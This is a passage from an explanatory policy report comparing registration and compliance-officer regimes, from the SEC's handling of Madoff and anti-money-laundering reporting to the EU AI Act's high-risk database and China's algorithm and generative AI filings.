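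The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business, all before or around the time of registration. It never confirmed his trades with an independent third party. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the depository that tracks ownership of American shares, but got them from Madoff instead. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, thought there was an excellent chance that a direct request to the depository would have exposed the fraud. In a later examination, an institution that Madoff said cleared his trades reported no activity in the account for the period in question, but the official who received this answer did not follow up.

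Registration failed because officials used a false entry to decide how closely to examine Madoff and never compared it with records he did not control. They knew about him. Two SEC offices examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told one of the teams.

### Madoff's brother as compliance officer

Peter Madoff had been the firm's chief compliance officer since 1969 and formally took on the advisory business in 2006. He was a lawyer, the second in command and a former vice-chairman of the industry's self-regulatory body. He supervised the firm's computer staff and had a say in hiring, pay and dismissals. He was more senior than most data protection officers and had more potential access to information.

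He did almost none of the checking. The SEC alleged that he filled in batches of review forms in one sitting, using pens of different colours to make them look like the work of many months. Two annual reports certified that he had tested the advisory business's procedures, but he had tested none of them and exercised no compliance authority over that business.

He was also not independent. His brother owned the firm, and according to the SEC, Peter received more than $20 million in salary and bonuses from 2001, as well as sham loans and invented trading profits. Reporting the business to the SEC would have destroyed his own income and sent his brother to prison. The law let the firm choose him and did not require anyone else to verify his reviews.

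In December 2008, clients asked for more money than the firm had. Madoff was arrested on 11 December and later received a 150-year sentence. Peter pleaded guilty to conspiracy and falsifying records and was sentenced to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Peter Madoff, Former Chief Compliance Officer And Senior Managing Director* (2012). He insisted he learned of the Ponzi scheme only about 36 hours before his brother's arrest, as PBS's *Peter Madoff Sentenced for Role in Brother's Ponzi Scheme* reported. Even if that were true, he had falsely certified for years that he had reviewed the business.

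Both safeguards made the fraud easier to sell. Peter Madoff signed a compliance certificate for an outside adviser four days before the firm filed its form, and the adviser kept its clients' money with the firm partly because of that certificate. Kotz found that Bernard Madoff reassured hesitant investors by mentioning the SEC's examinations. An AI company could use a register entry to reassure buyers in the same way, unless they understand that nobody has tested the product.

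The SEC responded in 2009 by requiring many advisers with control over clients' assets to undergo surprise checks by an independent accountant. This addresses the central failure because the accountant confirms that the assets exist. The agency also began prioritizing newly registered advisers, though the SEC (2023) said it still used Form ADV answers as one way to assess risk. Before Madoff's collapse, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had recommended that the SEC also collect firms' internal compliance reports. Those reports would help if the compliance officer were honest, but Peter Madoff's would have made the firm look safer.

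### Reporting customers to the state

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks and money-transfer companies must run an anti-money-laundering programme and appoint someone to manage it. They send *suspicious activity reports* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days running, just below the $10,000 that triggers an automatic report. The bank's software flags the deposits, an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, and the compliance staff decide whether to file. The bank normally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. Federal law protects the bank if the customer sues over the report.

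The legal duty to file falls on the institution, but British law puts more of it on the officer. Staff pass their suspicions to a *nominated officer*, who must tell the National Crime Agency if there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. An officer who fails to do so can be imprisoned for up to five years.

This kind of report makes the officer's work visible outside the firm, but it mostly exposes customers rather than the firm, which management finds easier to accept. American investment advisers don't yet have to file these reports. FinCEN adopted a rule in 2024 that would have required them to do so from January 2026, then moved in 2025 to postpone it until 2028.

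FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to its *Year in Review for FY 2023*. That is more than 12,000 a day for an agency with roughly 300 staff. The UK's National Crime Agency received about 860,000 in the year to March 2023. Officials cannot study each report when it arrives, so investigators search the database when they already have a name, an address or an account number.

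Surveys give mixed evidence of how useful the reports are. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to one.

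The two figures are compatible. An investigator may use a report without calling the bank, so 4% understates how many reports are useful. The 72% is the share of people who used any reports, and it could be that high even if most reports were never read. Neither figure measures how many crimes investigators would have missed without the reports.

### The case against Thomas Haider

MoneyGram lets a customer hand over cash at one outlet, often a shop, for someone to collect at another. Fraudsters used the service to collect money from people they had tricked, sometimes with an outlet's help. Thomas Haider was the company's chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008.

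In April 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department sent Haider and other managers an analysis of 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud involving transfers to Canada over the previous six months. One man ran four of them, which had drawn 150 complaints and caused losses of more than $300,000 in that time. The department recommended closing a number of the outlets. Haider had the final authority to close them, but the sales department objected and he left most of them open, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. The sales department also opposed a general policy on high-fraud outlets, and MoneyGram adopted none while he was there.

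He had also organised the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's totals for each outlet. An analyst might see one complaint about an outlet and find it unremarkable when the fraud department had forty. MoneyGram failed to file reports on many outlets that its own fraud staff had identified.

FinCEN fined Haider $1 million in December 2014 and sued to collect it. Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against institutions, but in 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota let the case proceed. He settled in May 2017 for $250,000, admitted the conduct above and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) described the settlement as apparently FinCEN's largest penalty on an individual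 and its first for mismanaging a compliance programme. In 2020, FinCEN fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000.

Haider had the information and the power to stop the business, so a penalty is easier to justify for him than for a data protection officer, who can only advise. But he had given in to sales managers who pressed him to keep the outlets open, and the case against him imposed no penalty on them.

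### Leverage and defensive reporting

Supporters of personal liability argue that it helps an officer resist such pressure. Before Haider's case, an officer who closed 49 outlets faced angry colleagues and perhaps a smaller bonus, but he risked little by leaving them open. Afterwards, an officer could tell the head of sales that keeping them open might end his own career as a compliance officer. FinCEN's acting director said the penalty would strengthen the profession by showing that its members did not tolerate such behaviour.

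A compliance officer's leverage depends on management wanting to keep the officer. A firm that finds its officer too strict may look for someone more relaxed, and candidates who understand the risks are likely to be the most worried about liability. In *Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020), the New York City Bar Association and several industry groups warned that fear of enforcement was discouraging capable people from taking or keeping these jobs. But the groups represent potential defendants and their employers, and a survey of worried officers would not show how many leave.

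Daniel Gallagher, then an SEC commissioner, raised a different objection in 2015. He voted against two settlements with compliance chiefs because he thought the rule punished those who took responsibility for a firm's procedures. An officer could reduce the risk of punishment by writing less into those procedures and leaving decisions to others. The SEC's enforcement director replied that the agency generally brought cases only against officers who joined in misconduct, misled the regulator or wholly failed to do their jobs. Peter Madoff would meet all three conditions, but an overworked officer who did part of the job badly is a harder case.

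Liability for missed reports creates another problem, because officers can protect themselves by reporting nearly everything. Suppose a report costs the firm $200 in staff time, and an unreported crime has a 10% chance of being discovered and bringing a $100,000 penalty. The expected penalty for not reporting a transaction is $10,000 multiplied by the probability that it is criminal, so filing is cheaper than not filing once that probability exceeds 2%. If the penalty rises to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the officer files reports on transactions that are almost certainly innocent.

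The economist Előd Takáts set out this mechanism in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank that fears heavy fines reports so much that investigators can no longer tell which cases it finds suspicious. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would discourage needless reports, though it might also discourage a small firm from filing a necessary one.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the American banking regulators tried to reduce some of the defensive paperwork by telling firms that they need not document every decision not to file. Defensive reporting also depends on how the duty is worded. A bank has to report suspicions, whereas a pathogen laboratory has to report a fairly definite event, such as a missing vial. An AI law that made an officer report any "possible bias" in a ranking tool would encourage the same defensive reporting as in banks. A duty to report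 a specified gap in scores between men and women would leave less room for unnecessary reports, but would miss faults the legislators had not thought of.

### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

The UK extends liability to the people who run the business. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced the earlier system for banks in 2016 and later came to cover most other financial firms.

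The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has three parts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must approve people in the most senior roles before they start. Firms certify each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules cover almost all staff.

Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which the firm sends to the regulator. It works like a register entry for a person, so an official who finds a fault in a bank's computer systems can see who was in charge of them. Under the *duty of responsibility*, the regulator can penalise that manager if the firm broke a rule in their area and the regulator proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers include the heads of compliance and money-laundering reporting and, at a large bank,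 the chief executive and the heads of major divisions. A manager in Haider's position could therefore be dealing with a sales director who risks losing their own licence.

Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reported in May 2026 that regulators had brought no cases under the duty of responsibility. They have used the conduct rules instead. In 2018, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. There may be no duty cases because managers now take more care, or because it is hard to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

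The government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Rules that took effect on 24 April 2026 give firms up to six months to report changes in managers' responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). This saves repeated filings, but the statement available to officials may name the wrong person until the firm updates it.

On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to replace approval with notification for some senior roles, though firms would still have to check the candidates. The PRA would keep approval for chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, and expects about 43% fewer applications, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Together the regulators estimate savings of around £2 billion over ten years. They plan to publish final rules by the end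 of June 2027 and implement them about six months later, but some changes need a bill still before Parliament.

The roles that would move to notification include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). These people check the rest of the firm, so outsiders could find it hard to notice a weak appointment. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that certified staff would also disappear from the public Financial Services Register. Senior managers would remain personally accountable, even those the regulator had not approved.

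### Evidence on misconduct

The PRA reviewed its own regime in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of survey respondents said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence about misconduct, because regulated firms were answering their regulator and the survey had no comparison group, but it does suggest that managers noticed the rules.

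Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar made a better comparison in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019). The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, moved most American advisers with between $25 million and $100 million under management from the SEC to state regulators. The study compared client complaints about these advisers, before and after the move, with complaints about advisers that stayed with the SEC. Complaints about the advisers that moved rose by 30% to 40% relative to the average rate.

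The advisers were still registered after the move, so registration alone did not keep their conduct at its earlier level. The move also took them out of the federal rule that requires a compliance officer, although some states had their own rules. The study therefore cannot separate the officer's effect from that of SEC supervision. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because some are unfounded and many cheated clients never notice.

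Registration data can still help a regulator decide whom to inspect. In *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (2012), Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken tested whether answers on Form ADV predicted later fraud. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases. Past legal violations and conflicts of interest were among the useful predictors. A regulator can check a disciplinary record against court files, but it could discover Madoff's missing accounts only by asking a third party.

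## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act creates an EU-wide register of products, whereas American investment advisers register as firms. The European Commission keeps the database, and providers must enter each high-risk system before they sell it. Anyone can read most of the entries. According to *Recital 131*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the database is meant to help the Commission and the member states with their work and to make AI more transparent to the public. The Act does not require an internal compliance officer.

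### Who registers, and where

Article 49 requires the provider to register itself and its system before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A provider outside the EU can do so through an *authorised representative*, a person or firm in the EU that has agreed in writing to act for it. The duty covers the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, whose makers use the EUDAMED database.

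| Who | Where they register | Who can see the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hiring tool | EU database | Anyone |
| Provider of a hiring tool that it considers exempt | EU database, with a shorter entry | Anyone |
| Public body that uses a hiring tool | EU database | Anyone |
| Private employer that uses a hiring tool | Nowhere | Nobody |
| Provider or user of a police, migration or border system | Restricted section of the EU database | The Commission and certain national authorities |
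| Provider of a safety system for power, water or traffic | National register | The Act does not specify |

The provider first creates an account and proves its identity, with documents that vary between member states, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It then fills in an online form for each system. No official has to approve the form before the provider sells the system.

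An authority may learn of a tool earlier if the provider tests it on real people before release. To try the ranking tool on a shop's actual applicants, the software firm must register the trial and submit a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to object unless national law requires express approval. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the registration unless the provider agrees to publish it, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*.

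### The ranking tool's entry

Suppose the firm wants to sell the ranking tool in Germany, France and Ireland. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what it must enter and keep up to date:

- its name and contact details, and those of anyone who files on its behalf;
- the tool's trade name and purpose;
- a short description of the data the tool uses and how it works;
- whether the tool is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
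- the member states where it is available;
- a copy of the EU declaration of conformity;
- the instructions for use.

The *declaration of conformity* is the firm's signed statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses in Annex III that can currently need an assessment by an outside testing body. For the ranking tool, the firm does its own assessment, signs the result and uploads it.

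The instructions for use are probably the most informative part of the entry. Article 13 of the Act requires them to include the tool's accuracy, any known circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. A journalist could therefore check whether the firm reports separate results for women. A firm that has found a bias may describe it vaguely, but its customers will rely on the same document, and a false statement could lead to a fine and to claims from those customers.

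The entry does not include the test data or the full technical file, which the provider keeps for inspectors. It also does not name the employers that bought the tool, so an inspector who discovers a fault can find the provider in the database but must then ask it for a list of customers.

### Who uses the tool

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early critique of the Commission's first draft. They argued that the draft relied too heavily on providers to assess their own systems, using standards written by private bodies. The draft also gave people affected by AI no right to complain to the authorities that would enforce it. It required only providers to register, so the database would have shown which systems were on sale but not where anyone used them.

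The final Act improved on both points. Anyone can now complain to the national authority, and public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system. If a city council buys the ranking tool to recruit clerks, it must register itself, link to the provider's entry and summarise its assessments of the risks to people's fundamental rights and personal data. A rejected applicant can look this up.

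Private employers do not register, so a job applicant rejected by a retail chain cannot look up the chain's use of a high-risk system in the database. The Act requires the chain to tell her that it used such a system on her, but does not expressly require it to name the product. If the chain doesn't name it, she cannot tell which of the database's hiring tools scored her. The Act also retains the self-assessment that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised.

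Public authorities also act as a check on providers. Under Article 26(8), an authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database may not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This resembles the customer check that McKernon and colleagues proposed for frontier models, but it does not bind private customers, so a firm that sells only to private employers would lose no sales under it.

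### Police, borders and power grids

Providers and users of AI for policing, migration, asylum and border control register in a non-public section of the database. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses have access to it. The Act requires these authorities to be data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence.

The entries for police and migration systems are also shorter. *Annex II*, a copy of the list by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the items that these entries can omit. They include the description of the data and how the system works, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A police force that uses such a system does not have to enter the summaries of its impact assessments either. A provider that claims a police system is exempt from the high-risk rules does not have to state in the entry which exemption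 it relies on.

Keeping some of this information from the public can be reasonable, since a suspect could use the instructions for a surveillance system to avoid it. But this does not justify giving the supervising authority a less detailed entry too. The authority can demand the missing documents, but it has to choose which systems to examine based on little more than a name and a purpose. The people affected, such as asylum seekers, also have fewer alternatives than jobseekers, who can apply to other employers.

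Safety systems for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity go into national registers instead of the EU database. Article 49(5) requires registration "at national level" but doesn't specify what an entry must contain or whether the public may see it. A company that supplies the same control software to power companies in ten countries could have to fill in ten different forms, as the retail chain did under the 1995 directive.

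### A tool that its provider considers exempt

A second firm sells software that reads each CV and writes a one-paragraph summary for the recruiter. Annex III covers software that analyses job applications, so the summariser is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). That article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The system must:

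- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work. The ranking tool profiles applicants, so it cannot be exempt. The second firm decides that its product only prepares the recruiter's assessment, and it may be right. But the software is arguably evaluating applicants if it describes one as "a natural leader" and another as "reliable". A summary that opens with a career gap can also lead to a rejection, even if the software scores no one.

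The firm makes this decision itself and must write down its reasons before the sale. If it concludes that the tool is exempt, it does not have to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs or provide for human oversight.

Honest firms may also misclassify their systems. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. Legislators have since rewritten the criteria and the Commission has issued guidance, so the unclear share may now be smaller.

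### The dispute over registering exempt systems

The Commission's 2021 draft had no such exemption. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting providers claim one, but only if they notified the national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act of 2024 replaced this review with registration. A provider could start selling at once, but its database entry had to state which condition it relied on and summarise its reasons.

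In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems. It considered the requirement a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and hand it over on request.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that without registration, providers would be less accountable and more tempted to claim the exemption without proper analysis. A public entry lets employers check a provider's claim before they buy, and puts the provider's reputation at risk if the claim is weak. It also tells the authorities about a system before it reaches the market, so they can ask for the documents in time. The two bodies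 also pointed to differing interpretations of the exemption, citing work by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

They also quoted the Commission's own estimate that at most 1,485 companies would each have saved €100, for a total of €148,500 a year. The Commission had put the cost of notification under the 1995 directive at about €130 million a year, roughly 875 times as much. The cost argument that helped end general notification therefore hardly applies here.

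The estimate may be too low. It seems to cover little more than the time to fill in the form, whereas a cautious firm may pay a lawyer to review a public statement about its legal status. Many more companies may also sell exempt software. But even if the true cost were twenty times higher, it would be about €3 million a year for the whole EU.

In its other argument, the Commission treats exempt systems as low-risk, but the only evidence for this is the provider's own assessment. The 1995 directive also allowed exemptions for harmless processing, but it required the state to define the exempt categories, whereas the AI Act lets each provider decide whether its own product qualifies.

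Parliament and the Council of the EU restored the registration duty in a reduced form. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amended rules took effect on 27 July. Recital 22 describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but calls for simpler and more proportionate content. Under the amending regulation, the entry therefore no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available.

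The makers of the summariser will therefore enter their contact details, the product's name, purpose and status, and the condition they rely on. Readers will learn that the makers consider its task preparatory, but not why. An Irish inspector cannot use the database to find the exempt hiring tools on sale in Ireland, because entries no longer have to list countries. Removing the summary and the list of countries saves the firm little work, since it still has to write the full assessment, which would take a few more minutes to summarise, and it presumably knows where it sells its product.

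The compromise keeps the most valuable part of the entry, which is that the system exists and who makes it. It loses much of the first benefit the EDPB and EDPS listed, because they wanted the public to see the grounds for each exemption.

### Why a hidden exemption is hard to police

An authority can ask for a firm's assessment only if it knows the firm has a relevant product. Without registration, the Irish inspector would have to search advertisements, wait for a complaint or write to every software company that might sell hiring tools. The Commission's figure of 1,485 companies averages 55 per member state, and an official could read that many short database entries in a day or two.

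Requiring exempt systems to register also makes a missing entry a sign of a possible violation. If exempt hiring tools must be listed, a rival who notices an unlisted tool has a reason to report it. Without this requirement, the tool's maker can answer that it is exempt, and outsiders cannot tell whether the maker has even written an assessment.

A firm that claims an exemption has to commit itself to a public description that others can test, and that can also contradict what it tells its customers. The Act's definition of *intended purpose*, in Osborne Clarke's text, includes what a provider states in its promotional and sales materials. If the makers of the summariser register it as performing a "preparatory task" while their website promises to "find your best candidate", a competitor can send both descriptions to the authority.

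Fines are capped lower for small firms, so deterring them depends more on the chance of discovery. A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever amount is lower, and the 2026 regulation extended this treatment to slightly larger companies. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000. If full compliance would cost €150,000 and the firm considered only the fine, it would gain from a false claim unless the chance of discovery exceeded 50%. The authority can also order the firm to correct or withdraw the product, which makes cheating less attractive, but it can do this only after someone has found the problem.

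Article 80 lets authorities re-examine a system if they have reason to think its provider misclassified it, and directs them to consider the database when choosing what to check. Whether they carry out these checks depends on their staffing, and the FDA's record on overdue clinical trials shows that a public entry does not guarantee enforcement.

### The dates, and the systems already on sale

The original Act would have applied to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The EU's amending regulation postponed the three sections of the high-risk chapter that cover classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

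The registration duty is in a different section of the chapter, and the regulation did not postpone that section. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of technology laws, notes that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk, and the exemption from them, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider also cannot properly declare that its tool meets the technical requirements, although registering in the EU database includes submitting a copy of that declaration.

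The legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. A firm needs those standards to test a tool's accuracy, but it can register the tool's name and purpose and its own address without them. The legislators could have required these basic details from August 2026 and the other documents later, so that the new authorities would start with a list of systems.

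The delay also increases the number of systems that may never appear in the database. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. The EDPB and EDPS warned that moving the date by sixteen months would exempt more systems in this way. If the ranking tool goes on sale in November 2027, the firm can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private employers' systems have no final deadline.

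Software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this protection eventually. But the rule gives the firm a reason to avoid large changes, including a redesign that would remove a bias. It also makes a tool's absence from the database harder to interpret, because for some years its maker can say that it was on sale before the deadline.

### The trial database

The European Commission has built a trial version of the database. On 26 August 2026, its *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems and its *Providers* page listed 18. Most of the entries look like test data. One provider was called "High Risk Test CY", and another gave Google as its website. The provider of "AI_BIAS", a system that used "data of candidates" in employment, had the web address of Spain's AI supervisory agency.

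These entries contain no information about real AI products, but they do show that the form and the public search page exist. They also show that systems can be listed under the wrong category, a weakness the Commission could still fix. The site listed a medical imaging system under employment, and a power grid manager and a water management system under essential services, although real safety systems for power and water belong in national registers. Testers may have chosen the categories carelessly, but some providers will too, and an inspector who searches by category would then miss their systems.

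The Commission has more time than the original date allowed, and the AI database is much simpler than EUDAMED, which became compulsory six years late. The AI database still has to connect providers, public bodies and a restricted section, and check identities with documents from 27 countries.

### The absence of an AI officer

The AI Act does not require any provider or deployer to appoint an officer like the GDPR's data protection officer. For each system, the database records the name and contact details of the person responsible for registration, who must have legal authority to represent the firm. That person may be a director who does not know how the system works.

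Article 17 comes closer for providers. It requires a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The makers of the ranking tool therefore have to decide who is in charge of checking for bias. They can choose the head of product development, and Article 17 does not protect that person from dismissal or require them to report outside the firm. The 2026 regulation also extended a simplified version of these duties, previously limited to the smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized ones.

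The closest duty on the employer's side is *human oversight*. Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that people can understand its limits, override its results and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The recruiter who oversees the ranking tool can reject its ranking on the spot, which a DPO cannot do. But she sees one vacancy at a time, so if the tool lowers women's scores by 5%, she is unlikely to notice from a list of thirty applicants, whereas an officer with access to a year's results could.

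The strongest duty to report falls on the authorised representative of a provider outside the EU. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, Article 22 requires the representative to end its mandate and immediately tell the authority why. But the representative is less independent than a DPO, since the provider chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it without similar limits, and a representative that often resigned would soon lose its clients. A provider based in the EU does not need a representative, so the authority receives no such warning about it.

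The idea of an internal compliance officer is older than the Act. In *Big Data* (2013), the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and the journalist Kenneth Cukier proposed a profession of "algorithmists" to examine automated predictions. Some would work inside companies and deal with people who believed a prediction had harmed them. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier modelled the role on the German data protection officer, who they thought had managed to serve both the employer and the law. The voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, made the milder recommendation that companies organise responsibility for AI ethics internally, for example by appointing a person in charge or setting up a panel. The Act did not make this a duty.

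Cost is a good reason for the Act to require registration but not a compliance officer. A firm of ten people can fill in a form for about €100, but a qualified officer would cost it tens of thousands of euros a year, even part-time. A weaker explanation is that the Act follows EU product safety law, which mostly regulates the manufacturer and leaves it to organise its own staff. The Medical Device Regulation is also product law, yet it requires a qualified compliance officer, so a company that sells AI for reading X-rays must have one, while a company whose software ranks thousands of job applicants does not have to.

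Neither the 2026 amendments nor the opinion of the EDPB and EDPS proposes letting an officer replace registration, as the 1995 directive allowed. The Commission's plan would have removed the filing for exempt systems without requiring anyone independent to check the provider's assessment. Because the form costs €100, excusing companies from registration if they appoint an officer would be an even weaker incentive than it was under the directive. To get officers into these companies, legislators would have to require them or offer relief from something much more expensive than registration.

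## AI registers already in use in China and in the public sector

Several governments already run AI registers with real entries, while the EU's database held little besides test data in August 2026. China requires companies to file certain algorithms and chatbots with its internet regulator. The United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom list AI that their own public bodies use.

| Register | Who files | Is filing compulsory? |
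|---|---|---|
| Chinese algorithm and generative AI filings | Companies that serve the public | Yes, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies | Yes, by statute |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies | No |
| UK transparency records | Public bodies | For central government, by policy but not by statute |

### Recommendation algorithms in China

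Since March 2022, China has regulated the software that orders a news feed, chooses the next video, ranks search results or assigns a delivery to a courier. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a provider must file its algorithm and assess its security if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The tool that ranks job applicants would probably not fall under this requirement, because an employer uses it privately and it hardly affects public opinion.

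The provider has ten working days after launch to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, a report on its security self-assessment, and a text for publication. It must also name the person in the firm responsible for algorithm security. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Because the service is already running by then, the filing is formally a notification that leads to an entry in a public register.

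In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained that the regulator, the CAC, receives far more information than the public. Firms must tell the CAC about their training data and whether the algorithm uses biometric information, such as face scans. The public sees only a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

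The first published list, from August 2022, had 30 entries and included some disputed systems, such as the software that the delivery company Meituan uses to assign orders to riders. In 2020, a Chinese magazine reported that delivery platforms' deadlines were pushing riders to speed and run red lights. Meituan's entry described roughly how the software assigns orders but gave no information on whether riders could meet its deadlines safely.

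China combines a register with an internal officer, but the officer's position is weak. The 2022 rules do not protect the officer from dismissal, give them the power to stop a launch, or require them to report the firm's faults. The officer mainly gives officials someone to contact or blame.

### When filing becomes approval

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, faces a stricter procedure. Since August 2023, providers have also had to file generative AI services offered to the public if those services could influence public opinion. A company with a chatbot built on its own model applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The local office reviews the application first, followed by the national office.

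The company first tests the model itself. Under a technical standard from February 2024, it had to write at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and factual errors. It then tested the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevented a company from passing with a chatbot that refused everything.

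Officials then question the model themselves. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval.

This procedure, which the rules call filing, works as a licence because a company needs a filing number before launch and officials can withhold it if they dislike the model's answers. Some of the checks are political. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). Another country could drop the political checks, but any authority that tests a model's answers before issuing a number will have some power over what the model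 may say.

A company that builds an application on another company's filed model registers the application with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 such applications by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so registered applications more than doubled in ten months. These totals count services and applications, not models or firms.

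Live applications must show users the model's name and filing number. The CAC publishes a list of filed models and the companies behind them, so users can check that a chatbot's number is genuine. McKernon and colleagues wanted business customers to make a similar check. The list leaves out test results, so users cannot distinguish a model that barely passed from one that did well. There also seems to be no independent estimate of how many services operate without filing.

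### American inventories and chief AI officers

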